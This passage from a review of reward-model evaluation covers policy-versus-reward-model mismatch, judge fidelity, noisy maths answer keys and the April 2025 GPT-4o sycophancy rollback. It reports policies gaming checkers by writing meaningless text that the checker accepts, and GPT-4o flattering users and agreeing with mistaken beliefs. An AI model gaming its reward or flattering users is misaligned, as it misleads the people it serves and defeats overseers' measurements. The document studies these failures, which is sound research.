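Most of this comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the datasets contain different prompts and answers. The exception is UltraFeedback, which has both an overall rating for each answer and separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness. Policies trained with DPO on the same 60,908 examples averaged 60.3 with the overall ratings and 61.0 with the average of the separate ones. This small gain came from better labels alone and was about as large as the gain from a reward model five times the size.

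Lambert, who worked on the study, presents the same results as a series of steps in *RLHF roundup*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter. DPO on an older, noisier dataset added 1.3 points to the starting model, better data added 2.9 and the switch to PPO added 1.2. After that, the 70B reward model helped on some tests but not reliably.

### Reward models that don't match the policy

The three Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment were closely related to the policy, because Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and differ in their later training. Malik and colleagues count a reward model as matched if it starts from the policy itself or from a later stage of Tulu training. They didn't try less closely related model families with PPO, because a reward model with a different tokenizer is complicated to connect to the policy.

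A weaker KL penalty did not remove the gap. But every run started from the same policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Llama-based reward models were a poor match for Tulu or bad at guiding PPO in general. Training a Llama policy with Tulu-based reward models would help settle this.

One possible cause is that reward models favour answers resembling those of their own base model. When Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models, those sharing a base model tended to rank answers from that model, or a close relative, higher than other reward models did. This has little effect under best-of-16 because every candidate comes from the same policy. PPO, however, rewards the policy for moving towards answers that resemble Llama's, whether or not they are better. The team did not test this explanation.

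The two reward models trained only on Skywork's prompts did poorly under PPO, which used prompts from the Tulu data. They also did worse under best-of-16 than eight of the nine well-matched models, so a best-of-N trial, which takes little compute, would have given some sign of the problem. The same trial would not have revealed the problem with the Llama-based models, which did best of all under best-of-16.

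The reward model and the policy don't always need to share a lineage. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs in which both answers are generally good but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. They then used six reward models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy. Two InternLM2 reward models, which are unrelated to Qwen, produced the best policies, which scored about 0.33, up from 0.14 before training.

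One of those two was the least accurate of the six, at about 54%. It is the main reason accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-N. Without it, the PPO figure would be 0.9. Six reward models are too few for either figure to be good evidence about the benchmark. The most accurate of the six still produced the best policy under both methods, so choosing by accuracy would have had no regret. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than they started.

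### Why best-of-N and PPO part ways

Best-of-N stays close to what the existing policy writes, since choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from that policy. PPO repeatedly updates the policy using the reward model's scores, so the reward model has to score answers that its earlier scores made more likely. Low reward variance also slows PPO but does not affect best-of-N.

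Under policy gradient training, a score also affects answers other than the one that received it. Shang and colleagues describe each answer y by a list of features φ(y), with similar answers having similar features. The push on an answer is then

$$\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y) \rangle$$

where π is an answer's probability, A is its advantage and the angle brackets measure how similar two answers are. The first term is the push that an answer gets from its own score, and the sum is the push it gets from the scores of all the others.

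Suppose the policy gives a vague answer 10% of the time and a confident answer in a similar style 40% of the time. The reward model scores the vague answer 0.2 below average and the confident one 0.3 above. Assume also that every answer's features have length one, that the similarity between these two answers is 0.5, and that the remaining answers have nothing in common with the vague one. The vague answer's own score then contributes −0.02 to the push on it, and the confident answer contributes 0.06, for a total of 0.04. Training pushes the vague answer up even though the reward model scores it below average, whereas best-of-N would never choose it when the confident answer was among the samples. A reward model's error about one kind of answer can affect similar answers in the same way.

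In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), best-of-N and PPO gave different results even though all the reward models started from the same model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Three of them did about equally well under best-of-N, as scored by a larger reward model used as the gold reward. Under PPO, two of the three quickly made the policy worse.

A best-of-N trial is therefore a useful test of a reward model for a team that plans to use best-of-N. If the team plans to train with PPO instead, a good result rules out some of the reward model's weaknesses, but the policy may still learn to exploit others that the trial didn't expose.

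### Judges that reach the right verdict for poor reasons

Many newer reward models are language models that write an analysis of two answers and then give a verdict. With these generative reward models, or judges, evaluators can check the reasons as well as the verdict. This matters because a judge choosing between two answers can easily be right by luck. A judge that finds the real difference in half of all comparisons and guesses in the rest will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

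*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models judging pairs of responses often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique. The same kinds of models rarely reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give an example of how this could mislead a policy. A user says a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and practical advice in a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. The judge correctly prefers the first, but only because of the bullets. A policy trained with this judge could learn to add bullets instead of sympathy.

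One experiment compared two judges of nearly equal accuracy. RRM-32B gave the right verdict on 74.7% of comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. Their scores on two other benchmarks were also within 0.6 points. Each judge was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The policy earned a point when the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and lost a point otherwise. Answers much longer than the reference lost automatically. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

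To grade the judges' reasons, Lai and colleagues first needed reference explanations. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, for HelpSteer3 by combining the comments of human annotators, and for the other two benchmarks by explaining a verdict it had been given. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in each reference and checked whether the judge had named them. By this test, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The fidelity score counts only correct verdicts with sound reasons:

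$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons})$$

This gives 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B, a wide gap between judges that accuracy could not separate.

The team then trained new judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. It rewarded some for every correct verdict and others only when the reasons were also sound. It used each judge to train a policy that had averaged 53.9 on eight tests beforehand.

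| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

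Across all the judges tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the policy's average, and fidelity had one of 0.95. The contrast was similar on RewardBench 2 (0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 for fidelity) and PPE (0.22 and 0.96).

These correlations are based on very few judges. Lai and colleagues don't state the number, but their description covers the six in the table and at least one version of RRM. Among the six alone, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, and six results are too few to establish that difference. Most of the contrast therefore seems to come from RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but produced a collapsed policy. Accuracy really did fail as a surrogate there, but the evidence is close to a single case.

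The same group also designed the score, trained four of the judges and ran the policy tests. It had trained two of those judges on almost the same criterion that the score measures, using a different model to grade their reasons. Gemini scored best on all three benchmarks, giving unsound reasons for at most 5.6% of its correct verdicts. Gemini also wrote the references and graded the answers, so this result is unsurprising and suggests that fidelity partly measures how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's. In a check of 53 verdicts, all from one judge, agreement with human graders was high, with an F1 score of 0.90.

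The controlled comparisons are more convincing than the correlations. When Qwen3-8B was rewarded only for its verdicts, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse than before. When it was also rewarded for its reasons, its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the verdict-only judge's on every benchmark, but the policy's average rose by 2.1 points. Some of this gain may come from information in Gemini's explanations, which the verdict-only judge never received.

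Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used GPT-5 to break each explanation written by HelpSteer3's expert human annotators into a checklist of three to seven specific points. A judge could give five reasons, and each could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't earn credit several times. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the points that a judge found.

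Among 19 language models, rationale consistency generally rose with accuracy, but some models with similar accuracy differed in consistency. OpenAI's o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. In one comparison, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models chose the right answer. o3 cited the fact that the other answer broke the limit, whereas o3-mini gave credit for the use of emoji and for a heading that described the advertisements as short. The best models found only about 40% of the experts' points. They may have missed some of these points because they gave other valid reasons for the same verdict, so a low score doesn't prove that a judge reasoned badly.

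Wang and colleagues also found that training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. This training lowered one judge's consistency from 25% to 21% and raised the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons as well raised consistency to 37%.

They tested one pair of judges by using each to train a policy, starting from a lightly fine-tuned Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, the policy's score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the verdict-only judge and to 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons. On hard prompts, it rose from 12.6% to 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, though the confidence intervals for those two results overlap. The judge trained on reasons was also more accurate, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench against 75.7%, so this comparison can't separate the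 effect of sounder reasons from that of more correct verdicts, unlike the comparison of the two 8-billion-parameter judges in *R-Align*.

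## Mathematics training: wrong answer keys and more accurate checkers

In mathematics, developers can often replace the annotator with an answer key and the reward model with a checker. The checker compares the policy's final answer with the key and gives a reward of one for a match and zero otherwise. Developers then train the policy with the same policy gradient methods as before, usually GRPO or PPO. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A wrong answer in the key corresponds to a wrong preference label, and a checker's mistake corresponds to a reward model's mistake. Policy quality is the share of new problems the policy solves, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

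### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Two 2025 studies suggested that it hardly matters whether the answer keys are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
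|---|---|
| Matching the correct key | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching that answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The result depended heavily on the model. OLMo2-7B made significant gains only with correct keys, and Llama models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell with the wrong and random rewards. It also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen's training data ended, the four substitutes changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct keys had a clear advantage.

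Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. They reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% reversed, the policy's MATH-500 score rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when they reversed none. At 50%, where the reward carries no information, training collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%.

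Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking the answer. The score peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the policy's reasoning grew so long that it reached the length limit before giving an answer.

### What the random rewards taught

These gains are easier to understand as changes in how the model used abilities it already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 96%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Shao and colleagues also got a 15-point improvement without training, by making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python.

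The reason random rewards would favor code is less clear. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far, typically 20%, from its value when the policy wrote the answer. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards would cancel on average. But a token that starts at 90% can't rise by 20%, so clipping can stop only its downward pushes. Training then tends to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write. Runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, apparently by chance.

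*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to identify the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the clipping and memorization explanations. It finds the bias from clipping too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

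Whichever explanation is right, MATH-500 is a poor test of whether correct answer keys matter for this model. If rewards assigned by coin toss produce 21 of the 29 points gained, correct keys can account for only about 8. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that large gains on Qwen can come from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

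### Replacing the wrong keys with truly wrong ones

In March 2026, Zhu and Kang reported in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many of the supposedly wrong keys in Shao and colleagues' data were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software failed to recognize the same answer in a different format.

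To clean the data, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. They compared the "wrong" keys with these lists, first with a symbolic checker and then with a GPT-5 judge. They removed the 16.4% of keys that matched a valid answer, which left 12,769 problems. A hand check of 100 of the judge's final decisions found no errors. An earlier check had found eight correct keys in a sample of 20. That would happen only about 1% of the time if the true share were 16.4%, so either the sample was unrepresentative by chance or the earlier check was stricter than the pipeline.

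They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500 and on two years each of the AIME and AMC competitions. Its accuracy was lower when more of the answer keys were wrong.

| Share of wrong keys | Loss compared with correct keys (points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 on average |
| 50% | 3.1–7.3, even with modified algorithms |
| 100% | 9.8 on average |

Making a tenth of the answer keys wrong lowered the score by 1.5 points, and each further tenth, up to all of them, lowered it by an average of 0.9 points. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO, including one designed for wrong rewards, which they gave the true error rate. None was consistently better than ordinary GRPO.

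When every answer key was wrong, the policy lost 11.4 points on AIME in the comparison of error rates and 10.0 in the paper's main comparison. Two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, so 11.4 points is about seven problems. The policy also lost about nine points on MATH-500, or 45 problems, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Cleaning the data may not explain the whole difference from the earlier study. Training with wrong keys gave a MATH-500 score 5 points lower than training with correct ones in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and 9 points lower in Zhu and Kang's. But Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps, and Zhu and Kang for 600. With all keys wrong, the policy's score peaked at around step 200 and then declined, while the score with correct keys kept improving, so longer training would have widened the gap even without the cleaning.

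### How a wrong key does its damage

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong key affects training only if the policy sometimes gives the answer listed in the key. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the policy gives 12 in eight of 16 attempts, 15 in four and other numbers in the rest. If the key lists 15, GRPO gives those four answers an advantage of +1.7 and all the others −0.6, so training discourages the right answer as strongly as the other wrong ones. If the key lists 7,000, no answer earns a reward and the policy learns nothing from the question.

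Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys were damaging because they came from the model's own mistakes. The policy earned 149% more reward from them than from correct keys, since it already tended to give those answers. It also explored less and wrote shorter answers, with the average on AIME falling from 1,343 tokens to 932. When a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right, the policy did worse than before training.

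Random keys did even more harm, leaving accuracy 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's. This is surprising because the policy's answers should rarely match a random number between 1 and 1,000. One possible reason is that GRPO magnifies rare successes. If one answer in 16 matches the key by luck, its advantage is 3.9.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They checked 600 training questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected wrong annotations in 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original annotations than on the corrected ones. The test set had also been corrected, so errors in it can't easily explain the gap.

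### Where the dispute stands

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when errors in the reward merely slow training and when they reverse it. Let J be the probability that a correct answer earns the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. If p is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, then under GRPO

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

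where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out eventually, however noisy the reward. When J is zero nothing changes on average, and when J is negative the wrong answers take over. Flipping 40% of rewards gives a J of 0.2, so a policy that is right half the time learns at a fifth of the normal speed. Flipping 50% gives a J of zero, which fits the failure that Lv and colleagues saw. It does not explain why Llama collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4.

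In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, training also changed direction where J crossed zero. Policies trained with J at 0.3 finished at about 15 or 16%, compared with 20.8% for those trained on clean rewards. The prediction that noisy training eventually catches up assumes unlimited time and no KL penalty.

The formula also assumes that a checker's mistakes are random among correct answers and among incorrect ones. A wrong key violates this assumption because the correct answer to that question never earns the reward and one particular wrong answer always does. J is therefore negative for that question, even if it is positive on average. Whether the policy improves overall depends on how far what it learns from other questions carries over, which the formula doesn't cover.

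Lv and colleagues also reversed rewards for whole questions, but this rewarded every wrong answer equally instead of reinforcing one that the model already favored. Their results cover 150 steps with batches of 128, so the policy trained on at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions, and training did not need to repeat any. Zhu and Kang's policy trained on each wrong answer key three times.

The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* concludes that most of the conflict disappears once one separates random flips from wrong keys that follow the model's own errors. The papers' figures also conflict less than their titles do. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards reversed, and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 points with 50% of keys wrong. A team could call training robust to such errors if it cares about the gain over the starting model,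 or call the errors destructive if it is competing with a team that has clean keys. The review still considers the cause of the gains from random rewards an open question. Of the 46 training studies it covers, 44 used a Qwen model, so there is little evidence on other model families.

### A more accurate checker that the policy learned to fool

Even with perfect keys, a checker can make mistakes. A simple rule may reject "180 minutes" when the key lists "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so the problem grows as the policy improves.

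Huang and colleagues tried to recover these answers by passing everything the rules rejected to a small language model, either DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as released or a version they had fine-tuned to check answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each checker and averaged its best results over six mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0 before this training.

| Checker | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that it accepted | Policy's average |
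|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules, then released model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Rules, then fine-tuned model | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

The two middle columns cover only answers that the rules had rejected, which are the hard cases. Fine-tuning improved the checker on both measures, yet the policy trained with the fine-tuned checker scored 1.7 points lower than the one trained with the original checker, and barely beat the one trained with rules alone. The table also makes the fine-tuned checker look better than it was, because it uses the best checkpoint of each policy. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. At around step 450, the reward from the fine-tuned checker rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell. The policy had learned to write text that had no mathematical content but that the checker accepted as correct, and its accuracy then collapsed.

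Greater accuracy was not itself the cause. Another checker, xVerify-3B, was much more accurate than either model in the table: 90% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 78% of right answers. Yet its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. Unlike the other two, it gives a verdict without writing out reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that this gives a policy less to manipulate, but the explanation is tentative because there was only one such run.

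A more accurate checker can also do little to improve the policy. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which an xVerify model, far better than a rule-based checker at classifying answers, raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points. When most answers are plain numbers, a rule-based checker already classifies most of them correctly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker mattered most on data where answers are hard to verify.

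### Why the fixed test gave no warning

Let e(y) equal one if the checker misjudges answer y and zero otherwise. A test set drawn from a distribution D and the training run at step t measure two different averages:

$$\text{test error} = \sum_y D(y)\,e(y), \qquad \text{training error} = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,e(y)$$

The answers in D stay the same, but training changes the policy π_t, raising the probability of the wrong answers that the checker accepts. On DeepScaleR, the dataset used for training, Huang and colleagues' figures imply that both the released and the fine-tuned model accepted only about 2% of the wrong answers that reached them. That figure covers the mistakes that language models ordinarily make in mathematics, not text that no model writes when trying to solve a problem.

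Suppose one in a million of the policy's initial answers is meaningless but the checker would accept it. A test set of 8,000 answers from that policy has less than a 1% chance of containing such an answer, and a team would need about three million answers to be 95% sure of finding one. Training with 64 questions per step and 16 answers to each produces about 460,000 answers in 450 steps, which gives a 37% chance of at least one such answer. If the question is hard and the other 15 answers fail, GRPO strongly reinforces the one the checker accepted.

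The growth is also easy to miss at first. If each step raises the odds of the meaningless answer by 5%, it takes about 190 steps to go from one in a million to one in a hundred, and only about 95 more to reach one in two. A team watching the average reward would see almost no change for the first two thirds of those steps.

Deliberate attacks on the checker find more of these errors than ordinary test answers do, but they don't predict which errors a policy will exploit. The released model also accepted many of Huang and colleagues' planted meaningless answers, sometimes more than 20% of a given type, yet their policy never exploited this. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a policy reached 0.6% accuracy when trained with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word, compared with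 85.6% with a correct checker. The policy did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time, presumably because solving the problem earned more reward.

Fixing a judge's known weaknesses helps but may leave others. The same review describes a team that retrained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

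### What carries over to preference training

Fixed tests fail for learned reward models too, because these models also have to score answers that their test sets never contained. The problem may be worse for reward models, because a rule-based checker gives most wrong answers exactly zero, while a reward model gives every answer a score, so training can keep pushing the policy toward higher scores. Exploitation is also easier to detect in mathematics, where GPT-4o's grades were a credible standard because they matched human judgments almost perfectly. By contrast, OpenAI's annotators and researchers agreed on only about three quarters of summary comparisons.

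Results about wrong answer keys carry over less well to preference labels. A reward model learns from all its labels together, so random errors in them partly cancel before the model is used to train the policy. A checker applies a wrong key in full every time that question comes up. But a wrong key directly affects only one question, while a mistake that annotators share can teach the reward model a rule that it applies everywhere.

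Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model in their mathematics runs, on open-ended requests from HelpSteer3, using reward models with accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85%. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85% reward model had a net lead of 4 percentage points over the policy trained with the 75% model, which is well within chance, and of 25 points over the policy trained with the 65% model. Accuracy may not be the only reason for the larger gap, because the most accurate reward model's scores also had a higher variance than the least accurate model's (0.19 versus 0.07).

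## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, released on good test results and withdrawn

When a model learns to fool its checker in mathematics, developers can catch it by grading its answers more carefully against an answer key. Most conversations with a chatbot have no answer key, so developers rely partly on whether people like the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in a trial had liked the new version. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should have corrected or questioned them.

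OpenAI explained the update briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. The release began on April 24 and reached all users the next day. Complaints started immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes an exchange in which a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

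By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

### What OpenAI changed in the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

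A thumbs-up differs from the comparison labels in the earlier experiments because the user rates a single answer, and rates it as the person who asked the question. Someone who asks a question because of a mistaken belief may well still hold that belief when rating the answer. The rating is good evidence that the user was pleased, but it is evidence that the answer was right only if the user can judge whether it was.

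OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A hypothetical example shows how this could escape notice. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the total by 0.12 in favor of flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.18 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.06 after all three, so training starts to push the model toward flattery.

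### Good results from tests of the policy

| Stage | Measurement | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Often useful, but can favor agreeable answers; no accuracy figure |
| Reward | Combined reward signals | No accuracy figure |
| Policy | Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good; none used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
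| Policy | A/B tests with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Policy | Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Policy, after release | User feedback and internal monitoring | Behavior did not meet expectations |

The results that favored the release came from tests of the trained model, which is the kind of testing the earlier cases seem to recommend. The failure therefore can't be blamed only on OpenAI trusting its reward model. The most influential test had much the same bias as the new reward signal.

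In an A/B test, some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups' thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side and how they use the product. The thumbs ratings were now also part of the reward, so they no longer independently measured the trained model's quality. Side-by-side choices and usage were separate measures, but they could also favor a model that pleased its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version OpenAI later released, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

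Approval can rise while answers get worse. If a share m of conversations involves a mistaken belief, the new model corrects such beliefs less often by d, and users approve of agreement more often than correction by g, then

$$\Delta\,\text{approval} = m \times d \times g$$

provided that nothing else changes. Suppose one conversation in ten involves a mistaken belief, the correction rate falls from 80% to 40%, and users approve of 75% of agreeing answers but only 50% of corrections. Overall approval then rises by one percentage point. If approval was about 69% to begin with, reliably detecting that rise would take roughly 34,000 ratings of each version, and a company with OpenAI's traffic could easily collect them. A dedicated test could detect the drop in corrections with about two dozen mistaken-belief conversations per version.

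This is the same problem as a shared annotator bias, but here it affects both the labels and the test of the final model. A second measurement adds little protection if its errors have the same cause as the first's.

The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during their hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before the release.

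The update had good test results but had also drawn a few subjective objections. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI knew and what it thought likely

OpenAI had direct knowledge of the dates, the tests it ran, the addition of the thumbs signal and its reasons for going ahead, but it was less certain about the cause. It called its account of the changes' combined effect an "early assessment" and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no test scores and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct way to measure that signal's contribution.

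Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain it more simply, saying that the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. However, the new signal is unlikely to explain all the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was among the last couple of updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it didn't want to lose its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

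It is also unclear whether most users disliked the update. People who complain publicly are not a random sample of users, and OpenAI has not published figures showing that average approval fell. The A/B test may have measured approval correctly, in which case the mistake was to treat approval as a sufficient measure of quality.

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
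- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release
- give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

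The sycophancy tests and the power to block a release address the shared bias most directly. Volunteers may notice problems that a brief trial misses, but they are still users judging whether they like the model. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before April 2025, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

### Do people's preferences favor agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and concluded that people and preference models sometimes favor sycophantic answers. More recent measurements suggest that this preference is real but uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to rate how agreeable the answers in three human preference datasets were. The grader also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct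 claim isn't sycophantic. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

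Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. But the largest figure in the table comes from Chatbot Arena votes on invalid claims about morality and relationships. Of the three groups, Arena voters most resemble ChatGPT users pressing a thumbs button, because they too judge answers to their own questions. The two answers they compare usually come from different models, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between them.

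Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, predict that bias towards agreement will be greater when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. They haven't tested this, and the evidence from the datasets is mixed. HH-RLHF's annotators were asked to choose as if they had written the requests, yet that dataset has the largest gap over all claims.

### From biased labels to a sycophantic policy

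Shapira and colleagues also work out when a preference for agreement will affect the policy. Let p be the probability that the starting policy agrees with a mistaken user, and Δ the average reward for its agreeing answers minus the average for its corrections. With a strong KL penalty β, optimization changes the probability of agreement by approximately

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

If p is 20%, Δ is 0.2 and β is 1, agreement rises by about three percentage points. If p is only 1%, it rises by 0.2 points, so agreement increases little in a policy that already corrects nearly everyone. Under stronger optimization, the highest rewards matter more than the average, and a few agreeing answers that are greatly overrated can reverse the direction in which agreement changes.

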